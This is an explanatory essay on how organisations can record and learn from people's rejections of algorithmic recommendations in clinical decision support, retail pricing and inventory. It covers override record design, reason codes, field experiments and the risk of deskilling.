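# Learning from human rejection of AI recommendations, and the risk of deskilling

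## What a rejected recommendation can reveal

Many organisations give their staff automated recommendations but leave the final decision to a person. Software may propose a drug to a doctor, a discount to a fashion buyer, a box to a warehouse packer or a bail decision to a judge. An *override* is a human decision that rejects or modifies an automated recommendation. In medicine, researchers have mostly treated frequent overrides as a fault to reduce. More recently, some researchers have treated overrides as a source of knowledge. The organisation keeps an *override record* of the case, the recommendation, the human decision and, where known, the reason and the outcome. Its developers use many such records to improve the software.

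Learning from rejected recommendations is attractive because the people who reject them are often experts, and collecting their decisions takes little extra effort. But if the software learns what these experts know, they may make fewer of the decisions that maintain their skill, and newcomers may never acquire it.

### One override from start to finish

*Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes an invented but realistic case in which a primary care clinician is treating a 67-year-old patient with heart failure. Guidelines favour an SGLT2 inhibitor, a type of drug that lowers the risk of hospitalisation for heart failure by about 26%, and the software recommends starting one. The clinician declines and refers the patient to a cardiologist. If the patient is then hospitalised while waiting for the appointment, that doesn't prove the override was wrong, because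 the patient might have been hospitalised even on the drug. Nobody can observe the *counterfactual outcome*, which is what would have happened if the clinician had started the drug.

The clinician could accept, modify, or reject the recommendation. Accepting means carrying it out unchanged. Modifying means doing something different but related, such as starting the drug at another dose. Rejecting means taking some other course, which may have little to do with the original proposal. A modification or a rejection yields a *preference pair*, meaning two options for the same case with a record of which one the person chose. Singh and colleagues consider a modification more informative than a rejection because it also suggests that the recommendation was nearly right and shows in which direction it was off.

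Acceptances are hard to interpret. In the same invented example, an experienced internist checks the patient's kidney function and potassium and then accepts the drug. A nurse practitioner two years out of training refers the patient on because he has never started this drug by himself. A third clinician, who accepts 95% of what the software proposes, accepts it without much thought. A simple count gives two votes for the drug and one against, although only the internist has really assessed it. The authors have a stake in the idea, since they work at a company, Altitude, and built their framework from its clinical operations. They have not yet published tests of the framework's predictions.

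### Why people override

The overrides that are most obviously useful for improving the software come from *private information*, facts about a case that the person has and the system lacks. For example, a patient tells her doctor that she has stopped taking her tablets, and the chart does not show it. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reports the reasons doctors gave for dismissing medication alerts. Several involved such information: the medication list was out of date, the patient did not have the allergy on file, or the electronic record lacked the patient's weight. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) describes category managers at Zalando, a European online fashion retailer, who may notice a trend before it appears in the pricing algorithm's data.

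Sometimes the person and the system have the same facts, but the person weighs them differently. For example, an internist might reject a recommended drug because of a high potassium reading that the software also has. If the internist is right, the system should be changed to weigh that reading differently. Adding a new field to the database would help only if a fact were missing.

People may reject a recommendation by mistake, or out of overconfidence, habit or a general distrust of algorithms. Managers at Zalando always propose the same discount for a product in every country, even where demand differs, because they have too many products and markets to set each discount separately. *Believing in Analytics*, a study of clearance markdowns at the fashion chain Zara, links a lack of trust in the pricing tool to status quo bias, the tendency to leave things as they are.

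Other overrides have practical causes. The clinician may agree with the recommendation but have no time to counsel the patient at this visit, or the clinic's protocol may require a cardiologist to sign off. According to the business school IESE, most of the Zara managers departed from the tool more when they had too many recommendations to check. The young nurse practitioner is a borderline case. He doubts his own ability to manage the drug, not the evidence for it, and a referral may even be the prudent choice for him. His override shows a need for training or support, and a developer would be wrong to treat it as a judgment on the drug.

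Finally, the person's incentives may differ from the organisation's. Where an insurer pays for each visit, a referral to cardiology brings in more billable visits and spares the clinician some liability, while the delay carries no penalty. Under a contract that pays for good results, prompt treatment makes financial sense. Singh and colleagues note, however, that clinicians rarely change their habits according to each patient's insurance. Payment affects care more slowly, through the services a clinic has built, such as pharmacist support and monitoring for patients on new drugs.

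These reasons call for quite different responses, but the rejection alone doesn't show which one applied. Asking the doctor to explain helps only somewhat. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, the most common explanations were "will monitor" and that the patient had tolerated the drug before, and some doctors chose "other" and typed nothing.

### Knowledge that experts cannot put into words

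Laziness and bad menus explain some of those thin answers. Another explanation is that experts often have *tacit knowledge*, which is skill or judgement that a person can exercise but cannot fully put into words. Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, begins with a cyclist, who can keep his balance without being able to explain how, even if his theory of it is entirely wrong. Recognising people is similar. The atomic spy Klaus Fuchs hesitated over photographs of a suspected accomplice and recognised the man only after seeing a film of him walking. Polanyi also included medical diagnosis. Textbooks list the symptoms of each disease, but the list is useless to a student who has not learnt to apply it at the bedside.

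Polanyi allowed that study can identify some of the components of a skill, and that this can help in training. But he denied that the components add up to the skill, because the learner must still discover the knack of combining them. He also thought that attending to the components while performing disrupts the performance. If so, a system that asks a doctor to justify each decision as she makes it could interfere with her decisions.

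The builders of expert systems met the difficulty in practice. These programs, which were most popular in the 1980s, reasoned from rules supplied by specialists, for instance to diagnose infections. *Knowledge Engineering*, a chapter that draws on experience with an early chemistry program, DENDRAL, describes how a programmer got the rules through a long dialogue with a specialist. Together they named the relevant concepts and spelled out the relations among them, while the programmer learnt enough of the subject to ask meaningful questions. *First generation expert systems* (1988), a review of such methods, criticised builders for documenting them poorly and tending to overvalue textbooks and experts' own accounts of how they solve problems. *Knowledge Acquisition*, on the computer scientist Tom Gruber's website, gives the difficulty of acquiring knowledge as the main reason why expert systems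 never became ubiquitous, though it also notes that ordinary databases were far easier to build and maintain.

Gruber's answer, in a thesis published as a book in 1989, was to have a program observe an expert at work and ask for a justification of each decision. In one experiment, the program interviewed a cardiac surgeon about treating a patient with signs of heart disease. An override record with a stated reason is similar, and it has one advantage over a general interview. The surgeon doesn't have to explain her whole practice, only why she departed from the recommendation in this case.

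Records may also capture knowledge that doctors cannot put into words. A doctor who cannot say what made a patient look ill can still order a test, and the order goes on file. Given thousands of such decisions, a learning algorithm can search for what distinguishes the cases where doctors overrode the recommendation from those where they did not, without anyone having to state the rule. According to a column in Communications of the ACM, computers learnt to recognise faces and speech in roughly this way, once labelled examples became plentiful and after attempts to write the knowledge down had failed.

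However, the algorithm can learn from the doctor's clues only if they are in the data. If she reacted to the patient's colour or gait and the system holds only laboratory results, the record shows that she disagreed, but the algorithm can't learn from it when to do the same. So an algorithm can in principle learn tacit knowledge about facts the system already holds, but it can't learn tacit knowledge about private information until someone finds a way to record the facts. Many expert overrides probably involve both kinds of knowledge.

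The same column also warns against romanticising tacit knowledge. Its author suspects that companies turn their written procedures into data and then have a machine learn the procedures back from the data. If a clinic requires a cardiologist's signature, it makes more sense to enter the rule directly than to infer it from several hundred overrides.

### How often people override, and why the rate is a poor guide

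*Adherence* is the share of recommendations that people follow, and the override rate is the share they don't. Override rates vary widely. Across the 23 studies of medication alerts that Poly and colleagues reviewed, doctors overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription* reports that packers in warehouses of the Chinese e-commerce group Alibaba depart from the algorithm's instructions for 5.8% of packages. Some do so because they know a better solution, and others because they cannot or will not follow the instructions exactly. Huelden and colleagues report that human interventions account for about 7% of daily price observations at Zalando.

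Doctors' override rates are eight or sixteen times those of packers, but the rates are not comparable measures of stubbornness. A medication alert interrupts a doctor who has already chosen a drug, and overriding it usually means carrying on as planned. A packer gets the instruction before starting and has to do something different to override it, such as taking a larger box. Zalando's algorithm sets prices by default, in product categories that contain about 39,000 items on average, and managers select the few they want to change, so a price that nobody looked at counts as not overridden. Override counts also don't reflect how much is at stake. Human interventions at Zalando covered 7% of price observations but about 15% of revenue.

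Even among similar alerts in similar places, the override rate is a poor guide to the quality of the decisions. In most of the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, pharmacists or physicians later judged whether each override had been appropriate. The share they judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%. The figures below, from the same review, all concern intensive care units.

| Type of alert | Study period | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
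|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney function | 2009–2011 | 74.4% | 27.0% |
| Kidney function | 2016–2017 | 97.1% | 87.5% |
| Drug interaction | 2016 | about 87% | 0% |
| Drug interaction | 2016–2017 | 91.9% | 82.0% |
| Dose | 2016–2017 | 93.0% | 88.8% |
| Dose | 2016–2017 | 96.8% | 43.9% |

For the kidney alerts, doctors overrode more often in the study whose reviewers judged most overrides appropriate. For the interaction alerts, reviewers in two studies with similar override rates reached opposite verdicts on whether the overrides were appropriate. Some of this variation may come from the reviewers, since each study used its own criteria. Reviewers within a study agreed closely on whether a decision fitted those criteria, but only five of the 23 studies examined whether patients were harmed. In all five, inappropriate overrides were associated with more adverse drug effects.

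A high override rate can mean that the alerts are bad. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support System* examined 382 alerts and found that only 28 (7.3%) were clinically relevant. The researchers chose 20 drugs because doctors often overrode their alerts, so the figure probably understates how often alerts in general are relevant. But for those drugs, doctors had good reason to override most alerts.

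A low rejection rate is also hard to interpret, because the recommendations may be excellent or nobody may be checking them. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a system's output without enough scrutiny, and the clinician who accepts 95% of recommendations is meant as an example. A manager who saw only her adherence rate could not distinguish her from a colleague who agreed just as often after careful thought.

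### A by-product of skilled work

Singh and colleagues estimate that a clinician with 200 chronically ill patients responds to 400 to 600 recommendations a week, so 50 clinicians would produce 500,000 to 750,000 records in six months. They offer these figures as orders of magnitude. Even if the figures are quite inaccurate, the economic advantage remains, because clinical work produces the training data as a by-product and nobody has to be hired to label it.

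That bargain depends on the care continuing to require skilled people, but the data is meant to make the software need correcting less often. Singh and colleagues want overrides to decline as the recommendations incorporate the judgement behind earlier ones. They expect the remaining overrides to be more informative because they will concentrate on the software's real blind spots. This could well happen if clinicians keep their skills. But if the routine cases were also what kept them in practice, they would be less skilled at handling the difficult cases that remained, and their overrides would be less useful where the software most needed correction. Old records would not fully make up for the loss, because drugs, patients and fashions change.

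An AI system could leave clinicians less skilled in two ways. *Deskilling* is the loss, through disuse, of a skill that a person once had. *Never-skilling* is a newcomer's failure to acquire a skill because a system did the work that would have taught it. The experienced internist is at risk of deskilling and the nurse practitioner of never-skilling, although Singh and colleagues think that working with the software might also build a clinician's ability. Finding out how the software affects skill requires an *unassisted test*, which measures how well a person performs with the system switched off. Researchers have tried to measure this in doctors who perform colonoscopies.

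Most research on deskilling concerns reliance on AI in general, and doctors could lose skill this way even in a hospital that kept no record of their overrides. Learning from those records adds to the risk only to the extent that it improves the software enough for people to practise or check less than they otherwise would. Evidence that doctors lose skill when they work with AI is therefore not, by itself, a reason to avoid recording their disagreements with it.

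## What to record when a recommendation is rejected

What an organisation can learn from an override depends largely on what it recorded at the time, because six months later nobody will remember why the clinician disagreed. Singh and colleagues advise building the recording into the software before it is used with the first patient, since adding it afterwards is much harder.

### The fields of a record

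Singh and colleagues propose a record with seven fields, (s, r, δ, a, k, c, o): the patient's state, the recommendation, the clinician's response, the action the clinician took, the clinician's identity, the organisational context and the patient's later outcome. The software can fill in most of them automatically.

The record should include a copy of the patient data the software had when it made the recommendation, because charts change. If a laboratory result arrives an hour later, a developer who looks at the current chart will think the clinician ignored it.

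The clinician accepts, modifies or rejects the recommendation with one click. A rejection gives the developer only half of a preference pair; the other half is what the clinician did instead. She usually orders the alternative on another screen a few minutes later, so the system should find that order and attach it to the record. If she modifies a prescription, the system should store the new drug, dose, route and frequency as separate entries.

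Recording who decided makes it possible to compare experienced and inexperienced staff. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System*, a study of 102,887 alerts in an academic emergency department, reports that residents overrode 64% of their alerts, fellows 61% and faculty 56%. This fits the idea that some overrides come from inexperience, but the residents also received nine-tenths of the alerts and may have been more tired of them. Supervisors could also use this field to judge staff, who may then have a reason to keep their knowledge to themselves.

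The organisational context includes how the insurer pays and whether a clinic protocol applies. The clinic can enter most of this information once, and it helps a developer distinguish rejections based on a clinic rule from those based on a medical opinion.

The outcome, such as a blood pressure reading at 30 days or a hospital admission within 90, is known only weeks later. It lets developers check whether the decisions they are learning from went well, though it reflects only the action the clinician took. Recording it takes none of the clinician's time, but the organisation must keep each record linked to the patient's later care. Some outcomes will still be missing because patients change insurers or go to other hospitals.

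The record would be more useful if it also included the model version and the time the clinician spent on the recommendation, both of which the software can record automatically. Without the version, developers may count overrides of an old fault against a newer version that no longer has it. A clinician who accepts a recommendation after one second probably did not consider it carefully, although a long delay may only mean that the clinician was interrupted.

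The third thing to record is the clinician's own judgement before she sees the recommendation. This would show whether the recommendation changed her mind or matched what she already thought. Several years of these judgements might also reveal that staff were losing skill, whatever the cause. They would be an imperfect substitute for testing clinicians without the software, because a clinician may try less hard when she knows advice is coming.

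This field requires her to decide twice. Singh and colleagues regard even ten seconds of extra input per recommendation as intolerable on a busy platform. At their estimate of 400 to 600 recommendations a week, that would take 67 to 100 minutes. A clinic could instead ask for the prior judgement in a small random sample of cases, because clinicians who chose the cases themselves would probably skip the awkward ones.

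### One complete record

The record below uses the earlier example of the nurse practitioner who referred a patient with heart failure to a cardiologist. The details are invented.

| Field | Entry | How it gets there |
|---|---|---|
| Case | Age 67, heart failure, kidney function and potassium within the safe range, no SGLT2 inhibitor | Software copies the chart |
| Model version | Heart failure module 3.2 | Automatic |
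| Judgement before the recommendation | Patient needs an SGLT2 inhibitor; a cardiologist should start it | Two clicks, in sampled cases only |
| Recommendation | Start an SGLT2 inhibitor at this visit | Automatic |
| Response | Reject | One click |
| Action taken | Referral to cardiology, four minutes later | Software links the order |
| Reason | Not comfortable starting this drug | One click |
| Person | Nurse practitioner, two years after training | Login |
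| Organisational context | Insurer pays for results; no protocol requires a referral | Clinic enters it once |
| Time spent | 40 seconds | Automatic |
| Outcome | Cardiologist started the drug on day 38; no hospital admission within 90 days | Software adds it later |

With the prior judgement and the reason on record, a developer won't mistake this rejection for a judgement against the drug. The outcome is reassuring, but it doesn't show that the five-week delay was harmless.

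### Five types of override

Singh and colleagues sort overrides into five types according to the source of the disagreement. Each type calls for a different change.

| Type | Source of the disagreement | What should change |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The clinician has private information | The system should start collecting the missing fact |
| Judgement | The clinician has the same facts and disagrees | The way the system ranks possible actions |
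| Workflow | The clinician agrees but lacks time, staff or tools | Nothing in the model; developers leave the case out of the training data |
| Protocol | An institutional rule takes precedence | The system should represent the rule as part of the context |
| Capability | The clinician lacks the skill or confidence to act | The system's estimate of the clinician's skill, and perhaps the support it offers |

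Misclassifying rejections can make the software's recommendations worse. Suppose 35 of 50 clinicians refer their patients because they have never started the recommended drug themselves. If developers file those referrals under judgement, the software will learn to stop recommending a suitable treatment. If they file them under capability, it can keep recommending the drug and add a dosing schedule and a checklist of laboratory values. Workflow overrides aren't useful for training, but a manager should read them, because large numbers of them are a sign that the clinic is understaffed or the visits are too short.

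The scheme has some gaps. The judgement type includes both the clinician who has all the facts but misreads them and the expert who is right. To tell the two apart, developers would need to know the clinician's skill in that area or what happened to similar patients. The scheme also has no type for software malfunctions, which are common. And one override can have several causes, so Singh and colleagues want the system to assign a probability to each type.

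In *Perspectives on Incorporating Expert Feedback into Model Updates*, Chen, Bhatt and colleagues (2022) distinguish feedback on how a model should behave in particular cases from feedback on a whole domain. Developers can respond to either kind by changing the data, the training objective or the model itself. An override is feedback on one case, but if the doctor adds that the alert should ignore eye drops, she has given a rule for every patient who uses them. Getting such rules is the main reason to ask people why they disagreed.

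### Fixed codes

Users usually give their reason for rejecting a recommendation by choosing from a menu, which takes one click and produces data that a computer can count. *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* (Wright, McEvoy and colleagues, 2019) covers a year of data from ten American healthcare organisations. The organisations' software showed 3.1 million drug interaction alerts, and users overrode 91% of them. The menus contained 177 different reasons in all, with between 3 and 100 at each site.

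Seven of the ten sites offered reasons that had nothing to do with drug interactions, such as "patient is NOT pregnant", often because they used one menu for every kind of medication alert. Users chose an irrelevant reason in about 4% of the overrides with a recorded reason. The share of careless answers could be higher, since a user can also pick a plausible reason at random. Three categories made up 78% of the answers: the doctor would monitor the patient, the interaction was not clinically significant, or the benefit outweighed the risk.

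If a doctor rejects an alert as "not clinically significant", a developer can, for example, review whether the alert is worth showing. "Will monitor" is less helpful because it describes what the doctor plans to do next and leaves open whether she thought the alert was wrong. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, a study of a blood pressure alert for patients with kidney disease, shows the same problem. Doctors most often answered that they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or discuss the matter with the patient. In the free-text comments, doctors wrote that patients could not tolerate the drug, that another physician was responsible or that they themselves disagreed with the recommendation.

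Making the question compulsory doesn't solve this. Two of Wright and colleagues' sites required a reason and got one every time, while response rates at the others ranged from 8% to 82%. But people who want to get past a screen will enter anything. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports that the most common choice at two Saudi hospitals was "physician approved override", which doesn't explain why the alert was overridden. It was chosen for 43.3% of overridden alerts. Users typed a reason for fewer than 0.5% of overrides, and 68% of those entries were meaningless characters such as "CCCC". A short, optional menu whose options match the five types would probably work better than a long, compulsory one.

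### Free text

Comments can reveal problems that nobody thought to put in a menu. A student researcher at Partners HealthCare, a hospital group in Boston, noticed angry comments while reviewing overrides. *Cranky comments* (Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues, 2019) then examined whether such comments could be used to find faulty alerts systematically.

Of the 282 alert rules active at Partners over almost two years, 120 received at least ten comments each, 36,369 in total. A reviewer read up to 50 comments for each of these rules and checked them against the patients' charts and the rule's logic. She classed a rule as broken if it had fired even once contrary to its own stated logic, and as improvable if it had failed to account for an important fact in the chart. A second reviewer checked the results. They found 62 broken rules and 13 improvable ones, together more than a quarter of all active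 rules. The true number may be higher, because they didn't examine rules with fewer than ten comments.

One alert was supposed to warn doctors when a patient on the heart drug digoxin had low potassium or no recent potassium test. Doctors complained that it fired for patients whose potassium was normal. The reviewers found that it misfired whenever the laboratory had entered a word, such as "hemolyzed", where the rule required a number. After the repair, the alert fired 474 times a week, down from 977. Another rule recommended a beta blocker for patients who were already taking one, carvedilol, because the software had filed that drug under a different class. The system already had the information both rules needed, so the remedy was to repair the rules.

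Few hospitals have the staff to read tens of thousands of comments, so Aaron and colleagues also compared three ways of deciding which rules to inspect first. Of 20 rules chosen at random, about 12 would have been faulty.

| Method of ranking the rules | Faulty rules among the top 20 |
|---|---|
| Share of alerts that received a comment | 8 |
| Share of comments with words or punctuation that suggest annoyance | 16 |
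| Share of comments that a trained classifier flagged | 17 |

The classifier did slightly better than the list of words expressing annoyance, but somebody had to label examples by hand first, and Partners dropped the classifier. The comments averaged only 25 characters, and the staff responsible for the alerts found they could read each day's comments in an email with the cranky ones highlighted.

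A language model can do some of this reading. *Why do users override alerts?* (Liu, McCoy and colleagues, 2024) draws on comments from Vanderbilt University Medical Center, where clinicians wrote 85,886 in a year. GPT-4 and two physicians separately summarised 3,919 comments on eight alerts. Five experts then rated the summaries from 1 to 5 without knowing their source.

The experts rated GPT-4's summaries as more complete than the physicians', with averages of 3.4 and 2.7. Ratings for clarity and accuracy were about the same. The abstract reports a significant advantage in usefulness, but the scores were 4.0 and 3.9, and the p-value of 0.011 was above the researchers' threshold of 0.01. They found no invented content. In one case, GPT-4 correctly interpreted "ambulatory" to mean that patients were walking about and so might not need protection against blood clots, while one of the physicians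 took it to mean an outpatient clinic.

GPT-4 was also sometimes too vague. It wrote of "specific medical circumstances" when a physician had identified a faulty time check in the alert. A single comment can expose a broken rule, and a summary of the main themes could easily leave it out. Newer models may well be more precise. Liu and colleagues estimated that a year of comments would cost $8.17 to process at late 2023 prices, so cost is hardly an obstacle. But they didn't test whether the summaries led anyone to improve an alert. Until somebody does, it seems sensible to have a model flag individual comments as well as summarise them.

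Free text also poses a privacy risk. Wright and colleagues chose not to collect it from their ten sites because, in their experience, it often contained patient information and occasionally passwords.

### Inference from patterns

In the third approach, Singh and colleagues propose that software infer the type of an override from what the clinician did, without asking her. Keeping the same class of drug but changing the dose suggests context or judgement, while sending the patient elsewhere suggests a protocol or a lack of capability. A clinician who rejects one kind of recommendation for every patient may lack a skill, while one who rejects it only occasionally is more likely to be reacting to the particular case. If 85% of highly capable colleagues accept what she rejects, a lack of capability becomes a more likely explanation.

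This saves time, but the one clinician who rejects what her colleagues accept may know something about the patient that they don't. The method also needs an estimate of each clinician's skill, which depends on how the software has classified earlier overrides. Singh and colleagues acknowledge they have not shown that these calculations settle on a stable answer, and they suggest starting from stated reasons and examples labelled by hand. Clinicians would therefore still have to be asked for their reasons, though inference can reduce the number of questions. A practical arrangement would be to infer a type for every override, offer a short menu of reasons and an optional comment, and interview clinicians about a few of the cases where the inferred and stated reasons conflict.

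### Asking for an estimate instead of an override

All of these methods try to infer what a person knew from her disagreement. Flicker (2025), in *Managerial Insight and “Optimal” Algorithms*, instead asks for the knowledge directly and leaves the decision to the software. He studies managers who must decide how much stock to order. In an example from the Darla Moore School of Business's *New Moore School management science professor* (2019), a manager hears that a hurricane has struck and realises that demand for generators will rise. The ordering software lacks this information, but the manager doesn't know whether to double the order, triple it or choose something in between.

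Flicker works with the newsvendor problem, a standard model in which a seller orders once and unsold goods are worthless. If each unit costs c and sells for p, the best order is

Q* = F⁻¹((p − c) / p)

where F gives the probability that demand will be at or below any given level. An item that costs €4 and sells for €10 gives a ratio of 0.6, so the seller should order enough to cover demand with a probability of 60%. The reasoning is that one more unit earns €6 if it sells and loses €4 if it doesn't, so it is worth ordering as long as the chance of selling it is above 40%.

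A manager can say that she expects to sell about 300, but the formula needs a probability distribution. Flicker's method, FIND, uses earlier forecasts to turn her single figure into a distribution. A simple version would compare her past estimates with the demand that followed. Suppose that in 60% of past cases demand was no more than 90% of what she had predicted. When she now predicts 300, the software orders 270. This order takes account of her news about the hurricane and corrects for her habit of overestimating, without requiring her to calculate an order herself.

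Flicker ran eight experiments, in which FIND outperformed every other way of ordering he considered, over a broad range of conditions. In the last four, participants received their private information as images, colours and tones, and FIND worked as well as it did with numbers. This suggests that people can turn an impression into a usable estimate without explaining it, which is encouraging for tacit knowledge. However, in a laboratory the experimenter can make sure the participants' information is useful. A real manager's hunch may be worthless, and she may have a reason to exaggerate it, such as getting the blame when stock runs out.

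The method also needs a judgement that can be expressed as a number and checked later. A seller can compare forecast demand with actual sales, although one who sells out never learns how much more they could have sold. A clinician's doubts about a drug are harder to reduce to a single number. FIND also moves the ordering decision from the manager to the software, so she has nothing left to override. She would keep practising her estimates but get less practice at ordering.

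### Logs and human oversight under EU law

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system once it is in use. The article doesn't require a general record of overrides, reasons or outcomes. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, the logs must also show who verified the results.

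Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Employers must also inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace. The Act therefore protects a person's ability to override a system but does not require anyone to learn from the result. Keeping logs for six months would cover an outcome measured at 90 days, but it is too short for studying whether staff lose skill over several years.

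These duties do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that this law moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment and education, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI embedded in products covered by EU safety legislation, the start date is 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

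The Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance. Singh and colleagues propose a dashboard that would use clinicians' overrides to estimate gaps in their skills and show those gaps to supervisors. An organisation that used its override records this way could come under the high-risk rules, even if the software making the recommendations is not on the list, as is the case for software that recommends a discount or a cardboard box.

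## Testing whether the rejections contain knowledge

Harmful overrides can look helpful under the obvious test of an organisation's override records, which is to compare the cases in which people overrode the system with those in which they followed it.

Comparing the results of overridden and accepted recommendations can mislead, because people choose which recommendations to override. Suppose a fashion buyer overrides the recommended discount on some coats, mostly popular ones, and accepts it on the rest. The coats she overrode earn €60 each, but would have earned €65 at the recommended discount. Her overrides lost the shop €5 a coat, yet they seem to have added €20 because the other coats earn only €40. Conversely, a doctor who overrides mainly for her sickest patients may have worse results in those cases than in the rest, even if every override helped.

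The €65 is a counterfactual outcome, which the shop cannot observe because each coat sells at only one price. A developer could try to estimate it by comparing coats that look alike in the data, but that works only if the data include everything that led the buyer to treat the coats differently. If she heard that a film star was about to wear one of them, coats that look identical to the developer are not comparable. Such private information can make her override valuable, but it also makes the comparison unreliable.

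Bail decisions add a further difficulty, because the court learns whether a defendant released before trial came back for his hearing and whether the police arrested him again, but nobody finds out what a detained defendant would have done. Researchers call such data *selective labels*, meaning outcomes they can observe only for cases decided one way. Retailers have a similar problem, since they can't see how well a part they decided not to stock would have sold.

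A retailer can avoid these problems by carrying out only some of its managers' overrides, chosen at random. A court can't reasonably ignore a judge's rulings at random, so economists have instead used the roughly random assignment of cases to judges in many courts.

### Ignoring overrides at a car-parts retailer

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) tested overrides at a retailer of replacement car parts. The retailer's software recommended removing underperforming products from particular stores. Its buyers rejected more than half of these recommendations and kept the products. George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* explains that the retailer then followed the buyers' overrides in some stores and ignored them in others, with the researchers assigning the stores at random. The trial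 lasted 12 months and covered more than 30,000 products.

The stores that ignored the overrides show what would have happened at the other stores without the overrides. The researchers chose these stores at random, so they should resemble the others in every respect, including ones nobody recorded. In the coat example, this would mean selling some of the overridden coats at the buyer's price and the rest at the recommended price, which would reveal the €65.

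Overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall. They raised it by more than 23% for growth-stage products, which are new to the market, but lowered it for mature and declining products. The overall effect was negative because most car parts are mature or declining products.

Kesavan and Kushwaha think that the buyers did better with new parts because they had information from suppliers. While a car is under warranty, its owner takes it to a dealership, which gets parts directly from manufacturers such as Bosch. The manufacturers therefore see which new parts are in demand before independent retailers have any sales history. The researchers learnt in interviews that buyers and suppliers talk about this all the time. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't prove it. An algorithm with no sales history makes poor recommendations for new parts, and a buyer could improve on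 those with ordinary experience alone.

### Overriding the forecast instead of the decision

Five years later, a similar experiment had the opposite average result. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025), in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, studied a spare-parts chain whose merchants could change the demand forecast that an inventory algorithm used to calculate what to stock. The merchants' adjustments raised profitability by an average of 4.92% compared with full automation.

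One possible reason for the difference is that merchants know something about demand but are worse than software at turning that knowledge into a stocking decision. Flicker's method for ordering stock rests on the same idea. But the two experiments also differed in other ways, such as the products and the software, so the contrast is only suggestive.

In a web appendix, Kesavan and colleagues show when an adjustment improves a forecast. Let ε be the error in the algorithm's forecast and η the amount by which the merchant changes it. The error after her change is ε + η, and its variance, which measures how widely the errors scatter, is

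var(ε + η) = var(ε) + var(η) + 2 cov(ε, η)

The term var(η) is the extra scatter that any adjustment introduces. The covariance is negative if the merchant tends to lower forecasts that are too high and raise forecasts that are too low. Her adjustments reduce the scatter only if

cov(ε, η) < −½ var(η)

A merchant can have real private information and still make the forecast worse. Suppose the algorithm predicts sales of 100 and the true figure will be 110. The merchant hears, correctly, that demand is rising, and she raises the forecast to 130. The forecast goes from 10 too low to 20 too high.

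The merchants at the spare-parts chain passed this test. The variance of their adjustments was 2,361, so the covariance had to be below −1,181, and it was −2,065. The adjustments reduced the variance of the forecast errors by about 1,770.

About two-thirds of the net benefit came from the tenth of the experiment's 17,476 products that had earned the largest margins in the previous year. The adjustments reduced profits on some low-margin products. Merchants had made larger changes to the forecasts for high-margin products, perhaps because they took more care with those forecasts. Forecasts improved a great deal for growth-stage products and hardly at all for established ones, as in the earlier experiment. But only 521 of the products were in the growth stage, and high-margin established products also became more profitable. This suggests that overrides can be worth keeping for important products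 as well as new ones.

### Blocking price changes at Zalando

Zalando's category managers can override the algorithm's price only by setting a larger discount. Huelden and colleagues ran two experiments in which the company blocked managers' changes for some products, leaving the algorithm's higher price in place.

If Zalando blocks the discount on one pair of boots, shoppers may buy a similar pair that is still discounted. That would shift sales from one group in the experiment to the other and exaggerate the effect of the block. To limit this, Huelden and colleagues sorted similar products into clusters and assigned whole clusters at random.

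The researchers also needed to predict which changes would do well. Zalando already has software that forecasts each product's weekly sales in each country at 15 levels of discount. They used these forecasts to compare the expected profit margin at the manager's price with the expected margin at the algorithm's price, then ranked all the proposed changes by the difference.

The pilot experiment covered 32,897 products in 12 countries and lasted 15 days. To avoid costly mistakes, Zalando included only the lowest-ranked half of the changes. The managers did not know about the experiment. The full-range experiment covered about 650,000 products in eight countries and lasted 13 days. This time, Zalando blocked every change in the chosen clusters, regardless of rank. The table shows how blocking affected the products that managers had wanted to change.

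| Experiment | Changes that Zalando blocked | Effect on revenue | Effect on profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Lower half of the ranking | −60% | +237% |
| Full range | All | −38% | −13% (not significant) |
| Full range | Lower half of the ranking | −21% | +10.5% (not significant) |
| Full range | Upper half of the ranking | −51% | −32% |

The two averages differ mainly because the experiments blocked different kinds of change. In the pilot, Zalando blocked only changes with poor forecasts, and profit rose. In the full-range experiment, it also blocked changes with promising forecasts. The profit it lost by blocking those offset whatever it gained by blocking the others, so there was no clear effect overall.

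The ranking therefore seems to separate good changes from bad ones, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. Blocking the lower-ranked half of the changes raised profit by 237% in the pilot and by a statistically insignificant 10.5% in the full-range experiment. Huelden and colleagues attribute the lack of significance to a smaller sample. A small baseline profit probably inflated the pilot's percentage, because some of its products were losing money at the managers' prices.

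The company's algorithm has to respect safety limits, such as a maximum discount and a maximum week-to-week price change, which protect the company against faulty forecasts. Managers can exceed those limits. This may explain why the company's own forecasts could identify changes that beat its algorithm, which would be odd if the algorithm had already chosen the most profitable price. Huelden and colleagues believe the best changes are those where a manager exceeds a limit and the forecast supports the change, but they have not tested this explanation. If it is right, part of the managers' contribution is knowing when a safety limit is unnecessary.

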